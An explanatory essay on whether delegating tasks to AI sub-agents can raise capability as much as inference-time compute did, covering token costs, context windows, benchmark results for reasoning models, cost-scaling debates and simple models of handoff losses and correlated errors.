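# Can delegation to sub-agents raise AI capability as much as inference-time compute did?

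## The question and the terms it needs

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained AI model uses while working on a task, as distinct from the computation used to train it. From 2024 onward, language models became much better at mathematics, programming and other hard problems, in large part because developers let them use more computation on each problem. Most of this extra computation went into longer reasoning by one model, or into many copies of the model trying the same problem, with a rule to pick an answer.

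A newer practice is delegation, in which one AI system splits a task and hands the parts to others. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, three widely used AI coding programs, already support it (Ding, Wang and colleagues, *MS-Eval*, 2026). It is an open question whether delegation could raise AI capability as much as inference-time compute did. The question concerns both what AI systems can do and how much text they process in doing it.

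### One task, done by one agent and by six

Suppose an analyst wants to compare the accounts of twenty companies and rank them by profit margin and debt.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. For the Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Developers measure the use of their models in tokens and charge by the token, including for those a model writes while thinking. If each company's accounts are 30,000 tokens long, or roughly 105,000 characters, the twenty sets of accounts total 600,000 tokens.

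The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including the response it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5 and several other recent models, and 200,000 for older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty sets of accounts would fit only in the larger window. Even within the limit, accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

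A model by itself only produces text. To open files or run calculations, it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its context and runs its tools. An agent is a model working in a loop inside a harness. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out, the result enters the context window, and the model chooses again until the task is done. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. Everyday usage is looser. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses "coding agent" and "coding harness" somewhat interchangeably, though it grants that, strictly, the agent is the decision loop and the harness is the software around it.

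A single agent would do the comparison one company at a time, opening each company's accounts and noting the figures. At every step the model takes everything in its context window as input, so it processes the first company's 30,000 tokens twenty times. Over twenty steps it processes 30,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 6.3 million tokens, and its context contains 600,000 tokens when it extracts the last company's figures.

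A lead agent can split the same job among five sub-agents. It writes five instructions, each naming four companies and the figures it needs. For each instruction, the harness starts a sub-agent with its own context window, its own prompt and usually a restricted set of tools. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness in which a sub-agent sees only its own part of the task and the lead receives only its final report. Each of the five sub-agents holds at most 120,000 tokens at once and processes 300,000 in total. Together they process 1.5 million, less than a quarter of the single agent's total. They work at the same time, so the job takes about as long as a job covering four companies, plus the time the lead needs to plan and assemble the ranking.

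*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this saving. It represents a task as a network of steps, with a link wherever a later step depends on an earlier one. If only one link joins two parts of the network, giving the parts to separate agents never increases the total context they must process. The proof assumes that the whole course of the task is known in advance and that the context is never shortened along the way.

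That omission affects the token comparison. An agent that noted each company's figures and then cleared the file from its context window, which Anthropic's software permits, would process only about 600,000 tokens. That is fewer than the five sub-agents in the example would process, unless they cleared their files too. In practice, teams have tended to use more tokens than single agents. In mid-2025 Anthropic reported that its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent.

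Part of the overhead is coordination cost, which is the tokens, time and errors that arise because agents must inform, wait for or correct one another. If the lead agent doesn't specify a currency, one sub-agent may report in dollars and another in euros, and the lead must then catch the mismatch and send the work back. Anthropic saw this kind of failure when its lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent explored the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

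The twenty companies form a divisible task, meaning that agents can do its parts separately with little shared information. Tracing a missing payment through one company's ledger would be poorly suited to delegation because each entry determines where to look next. Anthropic gives an example similar to the accounts, in which the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent with sub-agents found the correct answers, while a single agent searching sequentially failed.

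Models vary greatly in how readily they delegate as lead agents. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, Claude Fable 5 started an average of 4.9 sub-agents per task, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro started fewer than one. The models that delegated most did not gain the most from the harness, so the number of sub-agents a model starts is weak evidence of a benefit.

Finally, a team need not have a lead. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) distinguishes "centralized" teams, which have a lead, from "decentralized" teams, whose members message each other directly, and "independent" teams, whose members work without contact until their results are merged at the end. Hybrids combine a lead with direct messages between members.

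### Three ways to spend more computation

The analyst who doubts the ranking could use more compute on it in several ways. One is to have a single agent think for longer, by raising its reasoning effort (the setting that controls how much it reasons before it answers or acts) and letting it recheck its figures. Another is repeated sampling, in which the same agent does the whole comparison five times from scratch and the analyst keeps the value that most runs agree on for each figure. A third is delegation, which divides the companies among sub-agents.

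*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) defines the distinction by what each model call reads. A thread is a sequence of model calls, each of which reads only the task and that thread's own earlier output. "More thinking" means one long thread. "More samples" means several independent threads, with a fixed rule such as a majority vote combining their answers. A system counts as "more agents" if any call reads another thread's output.

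Samway and colleagues explain why someone would want to use a team. Longer thinking takes more time and eventually fills the context window. Repeated sampling avoids both limits, but it repeats the work instead of dividing it. Running the comparison five times means reading every company's accounts five times. A team can divide a single attempt across several context windows.

The categories still overlap. Every sub-agent is a model that thinks, and its developer can raise its reasoning effort. A lead agent can give the same company to three sub-agents and compare their answers, which is repeated sampling inside a team. The category can also depend on how answers are combined. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's scheme counts five independent runs as samples if a majority vote combines their answers, but as a multi-agent system if a model reads all five and writes a final answer.

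Delegation is a use of inference-time compute. The work happens after training, and the user pays for its tokens as for any other inference. Anthropic wrote of its own research product that "multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens". The useful question is therefore whether delegation can make productive use of more tokens once longer thinking and repeated sampling stop improving results.

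### What would count as a comparable gain

A gain from delegation should pass four tests to count as comparable to the gain from inference-time compute. A better score on one benchmark would not be enough.

**Range.** Performance must keep rising over several tenfold increases in spending. This condition is demanding for the teams that most researchers study. The teams Samway and colleagues studied cost three to seven times as much as a single agent, so comparing them with one agent covers less than one tenfold increase. Testing further increases requires running teams that cost a hundred or a thousand times as much as one agent and checking whether performance still rises.

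The gain must have **breadth**, meaning that it covers many kinds of task. Comparing accounts and searching for board members are close to ideal cases for delegation, so success on them is weak evidence of success on a proof or a program in which every part depends on the others. In 2025 Anthropic thought most coding tasks had fewer truly parallel parts than research did.

**Equal computation.** The team must do better than one agent achieves with the same computation, where the single agent may think for longer, work through the task several times, or both. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the arithmetic. Write *p*(team) for the team's score, *p*(one) for the score of one agent in an ordinary run, and *f* for the best score that non-communicating runs could reach on the team's whole budget. Then

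*p*(team) − *p*(one) = [*p*(team) − *f*] + [*f* − *p*(one)]

The difference *p*(team) − *f* is the coordination effect, and *f* − *p*(one) is the effect of using more tokens. For example, one agent might get 60% of the companies' figures right, a vote over five runs of that agent 72%, and a team using five times the tokens of a single run 75%. The team scores 15 points higher than the single agent, but 12 of those points can be gained by voting, without any teamwork. The remaining 3 are an upper limit on the coordination effect, since there may be a better way to use one agent that nobody tried.

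"The same computation" is also ambiguous, because an experimenter might hold different resources equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. No comparison equalises all of them. A team that does worse than a single agent given equal tokens may do clearly better given equal time, so a result can be interpreted only if the reader knows which resource was matched. A result shows that a team gains over a given single-agent set-up only if the single agent had at least as much of that resource. It rules out a gain if a single agent did as well with no more of the resource.

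Using a lot of compute does not in itself count against a team in this test. Once one agent's context window is full and more samples no longer help, *f* stops rising, and any further improvement from the team is a real gain.

For delegation to raise capability as much as inference-time compute did, training models to delegate must increase the gain. In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead agent's prompt contained human-written rules for dividing work: one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four sub-agents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. If models can learn to divide work in training instead, delegation could improve with each generation. Otherwise, its benefit depends on how well engineers write prompts for each new kind of task.

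Whether token use would also rise is a separate question, because capability and token use don't always rise together. Poor delegation uses tokens on duplicated work without improving the result. Good delegation could in principle use fewer tokens per task, as in the accounts example, but still raise total use if cheaper or faster results led people to give the AI many more tasks.

### Three answers

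Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, published an optimistic answer in August 2025, *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*. Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain, then researchers there, expected multi-agent systems to become "near-ubiquitous" and wrote that the gains from moving from hand-written roles to trained coordination "could be huge, at least on some tasks". They accepted that many of the improvements so far came from using more tokens, and saw teams' ability to put those extra tokens to use as an advantage.

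Researchers who compare teams and single agents on equal budgets tend to attribute the same improvements to extra computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, studied questions that require a model to connect several facts, and concluded that many reported advantages of teams "are better explained by unaccounted computation and context effects". They expect teams to become competitive where a single agent makes poor use of a long or noisy context, or where the team uses more computation.

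A third answer is that a team's value depends on how good its members already are. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) write in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent's success rate on a task passes a threshold. An earlier version of the study put this threshold at about 45%. They call it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Two of them, Kim and Liu, had written in January 2026 that smarter models "accelerate" the need for multi-agent systems, provided the architecture is right.

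## What inference-time compute has delivered

Before 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger models on more text for longer. Users usually gave a model one attempt at each problem. In the summer of 2024, two studies measured how much better a model could do with more attempts.

### More attempts, or a larger model

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling on benchmarks including SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs and requests from public software projects. They gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, up to 250 independent attempts at each issue and counted the issue as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests. The model solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

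Brown and colleagues call the share of problems that at least one attempt solves "coverage". In mathematics and competitive programming they followed it up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming contests. For most models and tasks, coverage *c* after *k* attempts roughly fitted the formula

*c* ≈ exp(*a* · *k*^*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model and task. Both are negative, so coverage climbs towards 100% as *k* grows.

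Coverage is useful only if someone can pick the right answer out of the wrong ones. Software tests and proof checkers do this automatically, but ordinary mathematics problems have no such checker. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tested ways of choosing one final answer, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. The largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

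Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether extra inference could replace a larger model. They trained versions of Google's PaLM 2 to revise wrong answers and to score the individual steps of a solution. They sorted 500 MATH problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one, and chose the best use of the inference budget at each level. Revising one answer several times worked best on easy problems, while a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked better on harder ones. Adapting the method to difficulty beat the standard approach of sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, with as little as a quarter of the computation (64 samples instead of 256).

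The comparison with a larger model needs some arithmetic. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D*(train) tokens takes about 6 · *N* · *D*(train) operations, and generating *D*(use) tokens with it takes about 2 · *N* · *D*(use). A model with *M* times the parameters multiplies both costs by *M*. A developer who keeps the small model and puts the whole difference into inference can multiply its inference computation by

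*M* + 3(*M* − 1) · *D*(train)/*D*(use)

Snell and colleagues set *M* at about 14. The formula then allows the small model about 16 times the computation per question if it will generate 22 times as many tokens in use as it read in training, and about 258 times if it will generate only 0.16 times as many. The small model with extra inference generally beat the larger one on easy and medium problems, or when expected use was low. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and training the larger model was a better use of computation.

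### Models trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1, at its highest setting for thinking time, with OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. The table gives results for a single attempt at each problem, except in the programming contests, where the models could submit up to ten solutions.

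| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (a US high-school mathematics competition) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile among humans | 11th | 89th |

Voting added much less. With a majority vote over 64 attempts per problem, GPT-4o scored 13.4% on AIME, a gain of four points, while o1 scored 83.3%. On GPQA Diamond, the same vote raised o1's score by less than one point. So voting over 64 attempts was not enough for GPT-4o to catch up with o1.

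OpenAI also published two charts that shaped much of the later debate. Both show o1's accuracy on AIME against computation on a logarithmic axis. One varies the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other the computation used for thinking. The points in both rise along a fairly straight line. OpenAI left the numbers off the computation axes.

It also said little about how the training worked. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, explained much of this in January 2025. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any worked examples from humans. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A simple rule scored each answer on whether the final result was right and whether the reasoning was between the required tags. The content of the reasoning didn't affect the score.

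The training compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The update then makes the text of the correct answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. When fewer answers are correct, each correct one has a larger advantage and so counts for more in the update.

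After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The answers also became much longer. The model began to check its work, go back and try other approaches, although none of this was specifically rewarded. DeepSeek attributes the longer thinking "solely" to the model's own adaptation. That is a little too strong, since its engineers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped then.

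### What a straight line on a logarithmic axis means

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as that from 10 to 100. A straight line on such a chart has the form

score = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(computation)

Each tenfold increase in computation adds *b* points anywhere on the line, so equal gains in score require multiplying the computation by the same factor.

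The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), measured the distances on OpenAI's chart for thinking time. He found that accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80% as computation grew a hundredfold, which makes *b* about 30 points. Each further ten points then takes 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as much computation. If 20% accuracy takes one unit of computation, 30% takes 2.2 units, 50% takes 10, 70% takes 46 and 80% takes 100. Going from 70% to 80% therefore takes 54 more units, which is more than going from 20% to 70% takes. Since no score can pass 100%, the line must eventually flatten, and Ord takes it to be the middle part of an S-shaped curve.

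A similar calculation is possible in dollars, using the prices Brown and colleagues paid. One attempt at a SWE-bench Lite issue with the DeepSeek model cost $0.0072.

| Attempts per issue | Cost per issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0072 | 15.9% |
| 5 | $0.036 | 29.6% |
| 250 | $1.80 | 56% |

The first fivefold increase in cost raised the score by nearly 14 points, and the next fiftyfold increase raised it by another 26. That is about 20 points per tenfold increase at first and about 16 later, so the score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of cost, flattening slightly. The highest score cost 250 times as much as the lowest but was still cheap, at under two dollars per issue. The exponential rise in cost does little harm when the starting price is this low, but it would do a great deal if the starting price were high.

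A straight line is also weak evidence of clever reasoning. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord, points out that repeated sampling alone produces similar, nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%. A better method would have a steeper line or a higher ceiling. The essay's example is human researchers, who gain more from extra hours on machine-learning tasks than AI models do.

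### How much came from training, and how much from longer thinking

Unlike their predecessors, reasoning models were trained to reason, and they write far more before answering. One can partly separate the effects of the training and the extra writing by comparing a reasoning model with the model it came from, at several lengths of thinking.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published about a year after o1, expresses the gain as an equivalent increase in training compute. It fits an S-shaped curve to ordinary models' scores against their training compute. It then uses the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model, and divides that by the amount used to train the reasoning model's predecessor. The ratio is about 9 for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks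 and several pairs of models, the central estimate is about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than their predecessors.

The range is wide because few models have both published scores and known training budgets, some reasoning models were built from base models that haven't been identified with certainty, and the result depends on how long the reasoning model may think. The estimated gain is still substantial. Ord puts the step from each GPT generation to the next, up to GPT-4, at about a hundredfold increase in training computation. On a logarithmic scale, the first reasoning models gained about half such a step without a larger training run.

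Epoch AI estimated how much of the gain came from training and how much from longer thinking, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can work with or without extended thinking. It assumed that the model was based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. But even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of the effect attributed to training came from longer answers.

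Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, corrects for this with the same data. He draws a line through the newer model's scores at different output lengths and measures how far below it the older model scores at the same length. That distance is the gain from training alone, and the rest of the newer model's improvement comes from writing more.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
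|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens on the MATH problems. Ord's accounting handles this better because it compares answers of the same length. But it rests on one pair of models, and the label "from more tokens" can mislead. The older model could not have gained those 28 points by writing 30 times as much, because it had never learned to use the extra length. Training to reason greatly increased the value of long answers but did little for short ones. Ord himself says that training taught the model to make productive use of long reasoning. GPT-4o's four-point gain from 64 votes fits this account, as does Snell and colleagues' finding that models needed special training before they could revise their answers well.

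Ord's other essay cites two estimates that increasing inference compute a thousandfold has about the same effect as increasing training compute a hundredfold. At that rate, 30 times the inference compute is equivalent to about 10 times the training compute (30^(2/3)), which agrees with Epoch AI's central figure. This is only weak support for that figure, because one of the two estimates is Epoch AI's own and the other comes from work on board games.

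### Whether the cost can keep rising

In his 2025 essays, Ord argues that improving AI through more inference-time compute will become too expensive. A developer pays for training once but for inference at every use. If a model needs 30 times as many tokens to reach its advertised score, every answer at that level costs 30 times as much, however many customers share the cost of training. The extra inference also takes time. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*, o1 took 70 hours on 400 visual puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

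More reinforcement learning also raises accuracy, and it adds computation to training rather than to each answer, but its returns are smaller. On OpenAI's other chart, Ord found that the line for reinforcement learning is only half as steep as the one for thinking time. A hundredfold increase took accuracy from about 33% to about 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's published curve for o3, o1's successor, roughly agrees, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a similar range. Developers could make such large increases because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. Ord estimates that going from o1 to o3 multiplied the computation used for reinforcement learning by ten but total training computation by only about 1.1. In July 2025, xAI indicated that it had used as much computation on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on the earlier training.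 From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training computation by 5.5.

The best results were already expensive. One version of o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) extends the argument to agents, using data from METR, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent fails at it half the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work at 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour at two-hour tasks, so tasks 2.7 times as long required about 25 times the budget. The software engineers it was measured against also cost about $120 per hour. For every agent, extra spending eventually brought smaller gains in task length, and Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly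 costs were rising as agents took on longer tasks.

The hourly figures are probably too high. Ord notes that METR had no exact prices for the OpenAI models and estimated them from o1's prices. The budget on METR's chart is also a ceiling for every task, so it must cover the longest tasks an agent completes. Dividing that ceiling by the length of a mid-length task overstates the task's hourly cost.

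Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a more general reply. It accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but disputes that the cost burden lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models. At that rate, a thousandfold cost gap, such as the one between o3 and a person on ARC-AGI, would close in three to four years.

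Epoch AI also thinks the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin. Ord had to read slopes off a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis. In a separate, much smaller-scale study, one training method improved more than twice as steeply as another, so the slope for o1 may be a poor guide to later models.

One contributor to *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* interprets OpenAI's position as saying that costs rise exponentially, but so does the value of what the models deliver. If a two-hour task is worth only twice as much as a one-hour task, its value cannot justify 25 times the cost. The cost could be justified if some long tasks are worth far more than their length suggests.

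Ord and his critics agree that the best available result is expensive when it first appears and much cheaper a year or two later. Even as prices fall, a user who wants the next ten points today still has to multiply their spending.

### Returns to longer thinking in 2026

Models trained like R1-Zero practise reasoning only up to a maximum length, and for some time it was unclear whether they could use much more compute per task than they had used in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, published by Forethought in November, reports that some models now can, and that they keep improving far beyond the most compute they used on any training task. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and considers it newer than inference-time scaling in general, with AI companies still learning to produce it. It could have a larger effect than the earlier gains. Tillman expects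 better context management, the use of several agents and other advances to make the gains from extra compute steeper and raise their ceiling. On that view, delegation would be one way that inference-time compute continues to raise capability, and it may be hard to separate the gains from each.

Older methods of using more inference-time compute have clearer limits. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model without special training in long reasoning, on 1,000 questions from a broad knowledge and reasoning test. One ordinary attempt scored 64.3%. A majority vote over ten samples scored 68.7%, and adding more samples brought no further improvement. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer used more compute than a single attempt but scored lower.

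The same experiment bears on Snell and colleagues' finding that extra inference does little for the hardest problems. Averaged over all the methods tested, some of which used several agents, 15 to 20 times the computation raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard questions and from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy ones. The gain in percentage points was four times as large on hard questions, but easy questions had little room to improve. The extra computation eliminated 39% of the errors on easy questions and 10% of those on hard ones. More than four-fifths of the hard questions remained unsolved at every budget tried.

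Ord notes that in METR's data for late 2025, the older o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 with small token budgets, and the newer models did better only with larger ones. Published performance curves generally stop well short of a current model's context window, so they don't show how a single agent performs when its window is nearly full, which is where delegation can help most.

Some tasks have gained little from inference-time compute. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with ordinary ones across its collection of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of them and gains of more than five points on most of the others. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken were among the tasks that barely improved. Human judges in 2024 likewise did not prefer o1-preview, the early release of o1, to GPT-4o on some writing tasks. The larger gains came in mathematics and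 programming, where developers can check answers by rule and therefore train models on them. Such tasks are unusually common in benchmarks, so the share of ordinary work that has improved is probably below 90%.

### What a second rise would have to match

By Epoch AI's central estimate, a team would have to perform like a single agent whose underlying model had received about ten times the training compute to equal the first reasoning models. Teams can also be compared with the slope of the o1 curve, where the early figures are less favourable. In October 2026, *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reported an analysis by Ord in which using ten times as many agents improved results as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that ratio held at every scale, matching a hundredfold increase in one agent's thinking would take between about 700 and 16,000 times as many agents. A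 team can still finish sooner, which Ord considers the main reason to use one.

Longer thinking also helped with problems that people wouldn't normally split up, such as a single competition question. To match that breadth, delegation would have to help with these problems too.

The first rise was unusually smooth. Accuracy followed a nearly straight line over a hundredfold range of thinking time, and coverage grew steadily up to 10,000 samples. Developers could estimate the gain from the next tenfold increase before paying for it.

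Of these comparisons, training may be the hardest for delegation to match. Most of the value of long reasoning appeared only after models were trained to do it, and R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers in training that a simple rule could mark as right or wrong. If a lead agent were trained to delegate by the same method, every attempt would need a marked result and would involve the work of a whole team of agents.

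## Theory: what dividing work can add and what limits it

When a team and a single agent run the same model on the same number of tokens, any advantage of the team must come from how it arranges the work. Its members can use separate context windows, make independent attempts at one problem, work at the same time and check one another's results. A simple formula describes the gain from each of these, but each formula rests on an assumption that many real tasks violate.

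### Separate context windows

Suppose an agent makes 100 model calls, each adding 1,000 tokens to its context. It rereads its whole context at each call, so it reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens in total. If ten agents make ten calls each, every agent reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55,000 tokens, and the team reads 550,000. Dividing the work saves memory in a similar way. Epoch AI points out that a model working through five separate subtasks in sequence still holds data on the first four in memory when it reaches the fifth.

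The calculation assumes that no agent needs what the others have read. If every agent must start with the 90,000 tokens that the other nine read in total, each of the 100 calls reads 90,000 more tokens. The team then reads 9.55 million tokens, nearly twice as many as the single agent. The team and the single agent read the same number of tokens when each agent on the team needs about half of the others' material from the start.

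Reading less saves money, but it improves the answers only if the model makes more mistakes when its context is long. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh that benefit against the information lost when one agent passes a summary to the next. In the simplest version of their analysis, a step succeeds with probability *e*^(−*g*), where

*g* = *g*₀ + *λ* · (tokens in the context)

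A larger *λ* means that the model copes worse with long contexts. Each handoff adds a fixed loss *h*. If every step adds *k* tokens and every summary is *s* tokens long, a chain of agents that hand over after each step beats a single agent once the number of steps exceeds

2(*h* + *λs*) / (*λk*)

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The values *g*₀ = 0.002, *λ* = 0.000005 and *h* = 0.02 are illustrative. They give a new agent an error rate of about 1% per transaction, while a single agent's error rate rises to 19% by the hundredth. The formula gives 21.5, so the chain wins from 22 transactions onward. Handing over every time is wasteful, however. The best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2*h*/*λk*), which here is 4.5. Working through the sums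 gives these chances of completing a whole ledger without an error:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent for each transaction | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

If accuracy did not depend on context length, *λ* would be zero and a single agent would do at least as well as any chain, however long the task. Tran and Kiela reached the same conclusion from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. Their proof assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Anchan and Sen argue that much of the disagreement among theorists comes from different assumptions about how accuracy depends on context length.

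They measured the curve for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, by placing up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the instructions and an arithmetic problem. The arithmetic error rate barely changed, from 5.5% with no added text to 6.0% with the most. But the share of responses that omitted the requested answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%, and 47 of those 51 responses still gave the correct number. Whether long contexts harm this model therefore depends on whether a missing answer line counts as a failure, and repeating an instruction may sometimes help as much as using a new agent.

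The ledger experiment is a better test. Anchan and Sen measured the same model's error curve and handoff loss on real runs, and used only these measurements to predict how a chain of agents handling five transactions each would perform. They predicted that the chain would overtake the single agent at 10 transactions. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They ran nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover remains untested. The formula is also untested on other models and tasks.

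The chain is no faster than a single agent, because its agents work one after another. A single agent that cleared its context every five transactions and kept a note would gain just as much accuracy. Better models would also postpone the crossover. In the example, halving *λ* moves it from 22 transactions to 42. Fresh contexts can't make up for a model's failures at individual steps, and delegating doesn't guarantee a gain even when the subtasks are independent. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), giving separate web searches to separate agents did not consistently improve accuracy.

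### Independent attempts and shared errors

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 10, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 65% if the attempts are independent. If all ten succeed or fail together, it stays at 10%. Real attempts fall somewhere between. Suppose all attempts share one outcome with probability *ρ* and are otherwise independent. With *ρ* = 0.5, the chance for ten attempts is 38%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 55%.

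These figures are for coverage, so imperfect selection lowers them. If the selection method finds the correct attempt 80% of the time, the 65% falls to 52%.

Whether parallel attempts beat longer thinking on the same compute budget also depends on shared errors. Anchan and Sen prove that as the budget grows, the error of a majority vote falls to a floor set by the problems on which most attempts fail together. A single agent that thinks longer has its own error floor, and the method with the lower floor is eventually more accurate. The voting floor cannot be calculated from the error rate and the correlation between attempts alone. For a step with a 5.5% error rate and a correlation of 0.12, the floor is 0.7% if failures follow the all-or-nothing pattern above, but could be as high as 3.1% under other patterns. Anchan and Sen also discuss a more optimistic theorem by Tang and colleagues,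 in which a team's relative advantage grows without limit as tasks get longer. That theorem assumes that the team's attempts are independent and does not count the extra computation they use.

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much correlated observations are worth. If *N* agents have a correlation *ρ* between each pair, they carry as much information as

*N*(eff) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) · *ρ*)

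independent agents. Thirty agents with a correlation of 0.1 count as 7.7, and with a correlation of 0.8 they count as 1.2. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, extend this formula to cases where the correlation changes with team size. The name refers to Maximilien Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments, published in 1913, in which output per person fell as groups grew. They set *ρ* = *c* · *N*^(−*β*), so that a team's efficiency is

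*N*(eff) / *N* = 1 / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1) · *N*^(−*β*))

The parameter *c* sets the level of redundancy, and *β* sets how fast the correlation falls as the team grows. If *β* is 0, the effective size cannot exceed 1/*c*. If *β* is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, roughly as *N*^*β*/*c*. It grows in proportion to the number of agents only if *β* is at least 1.

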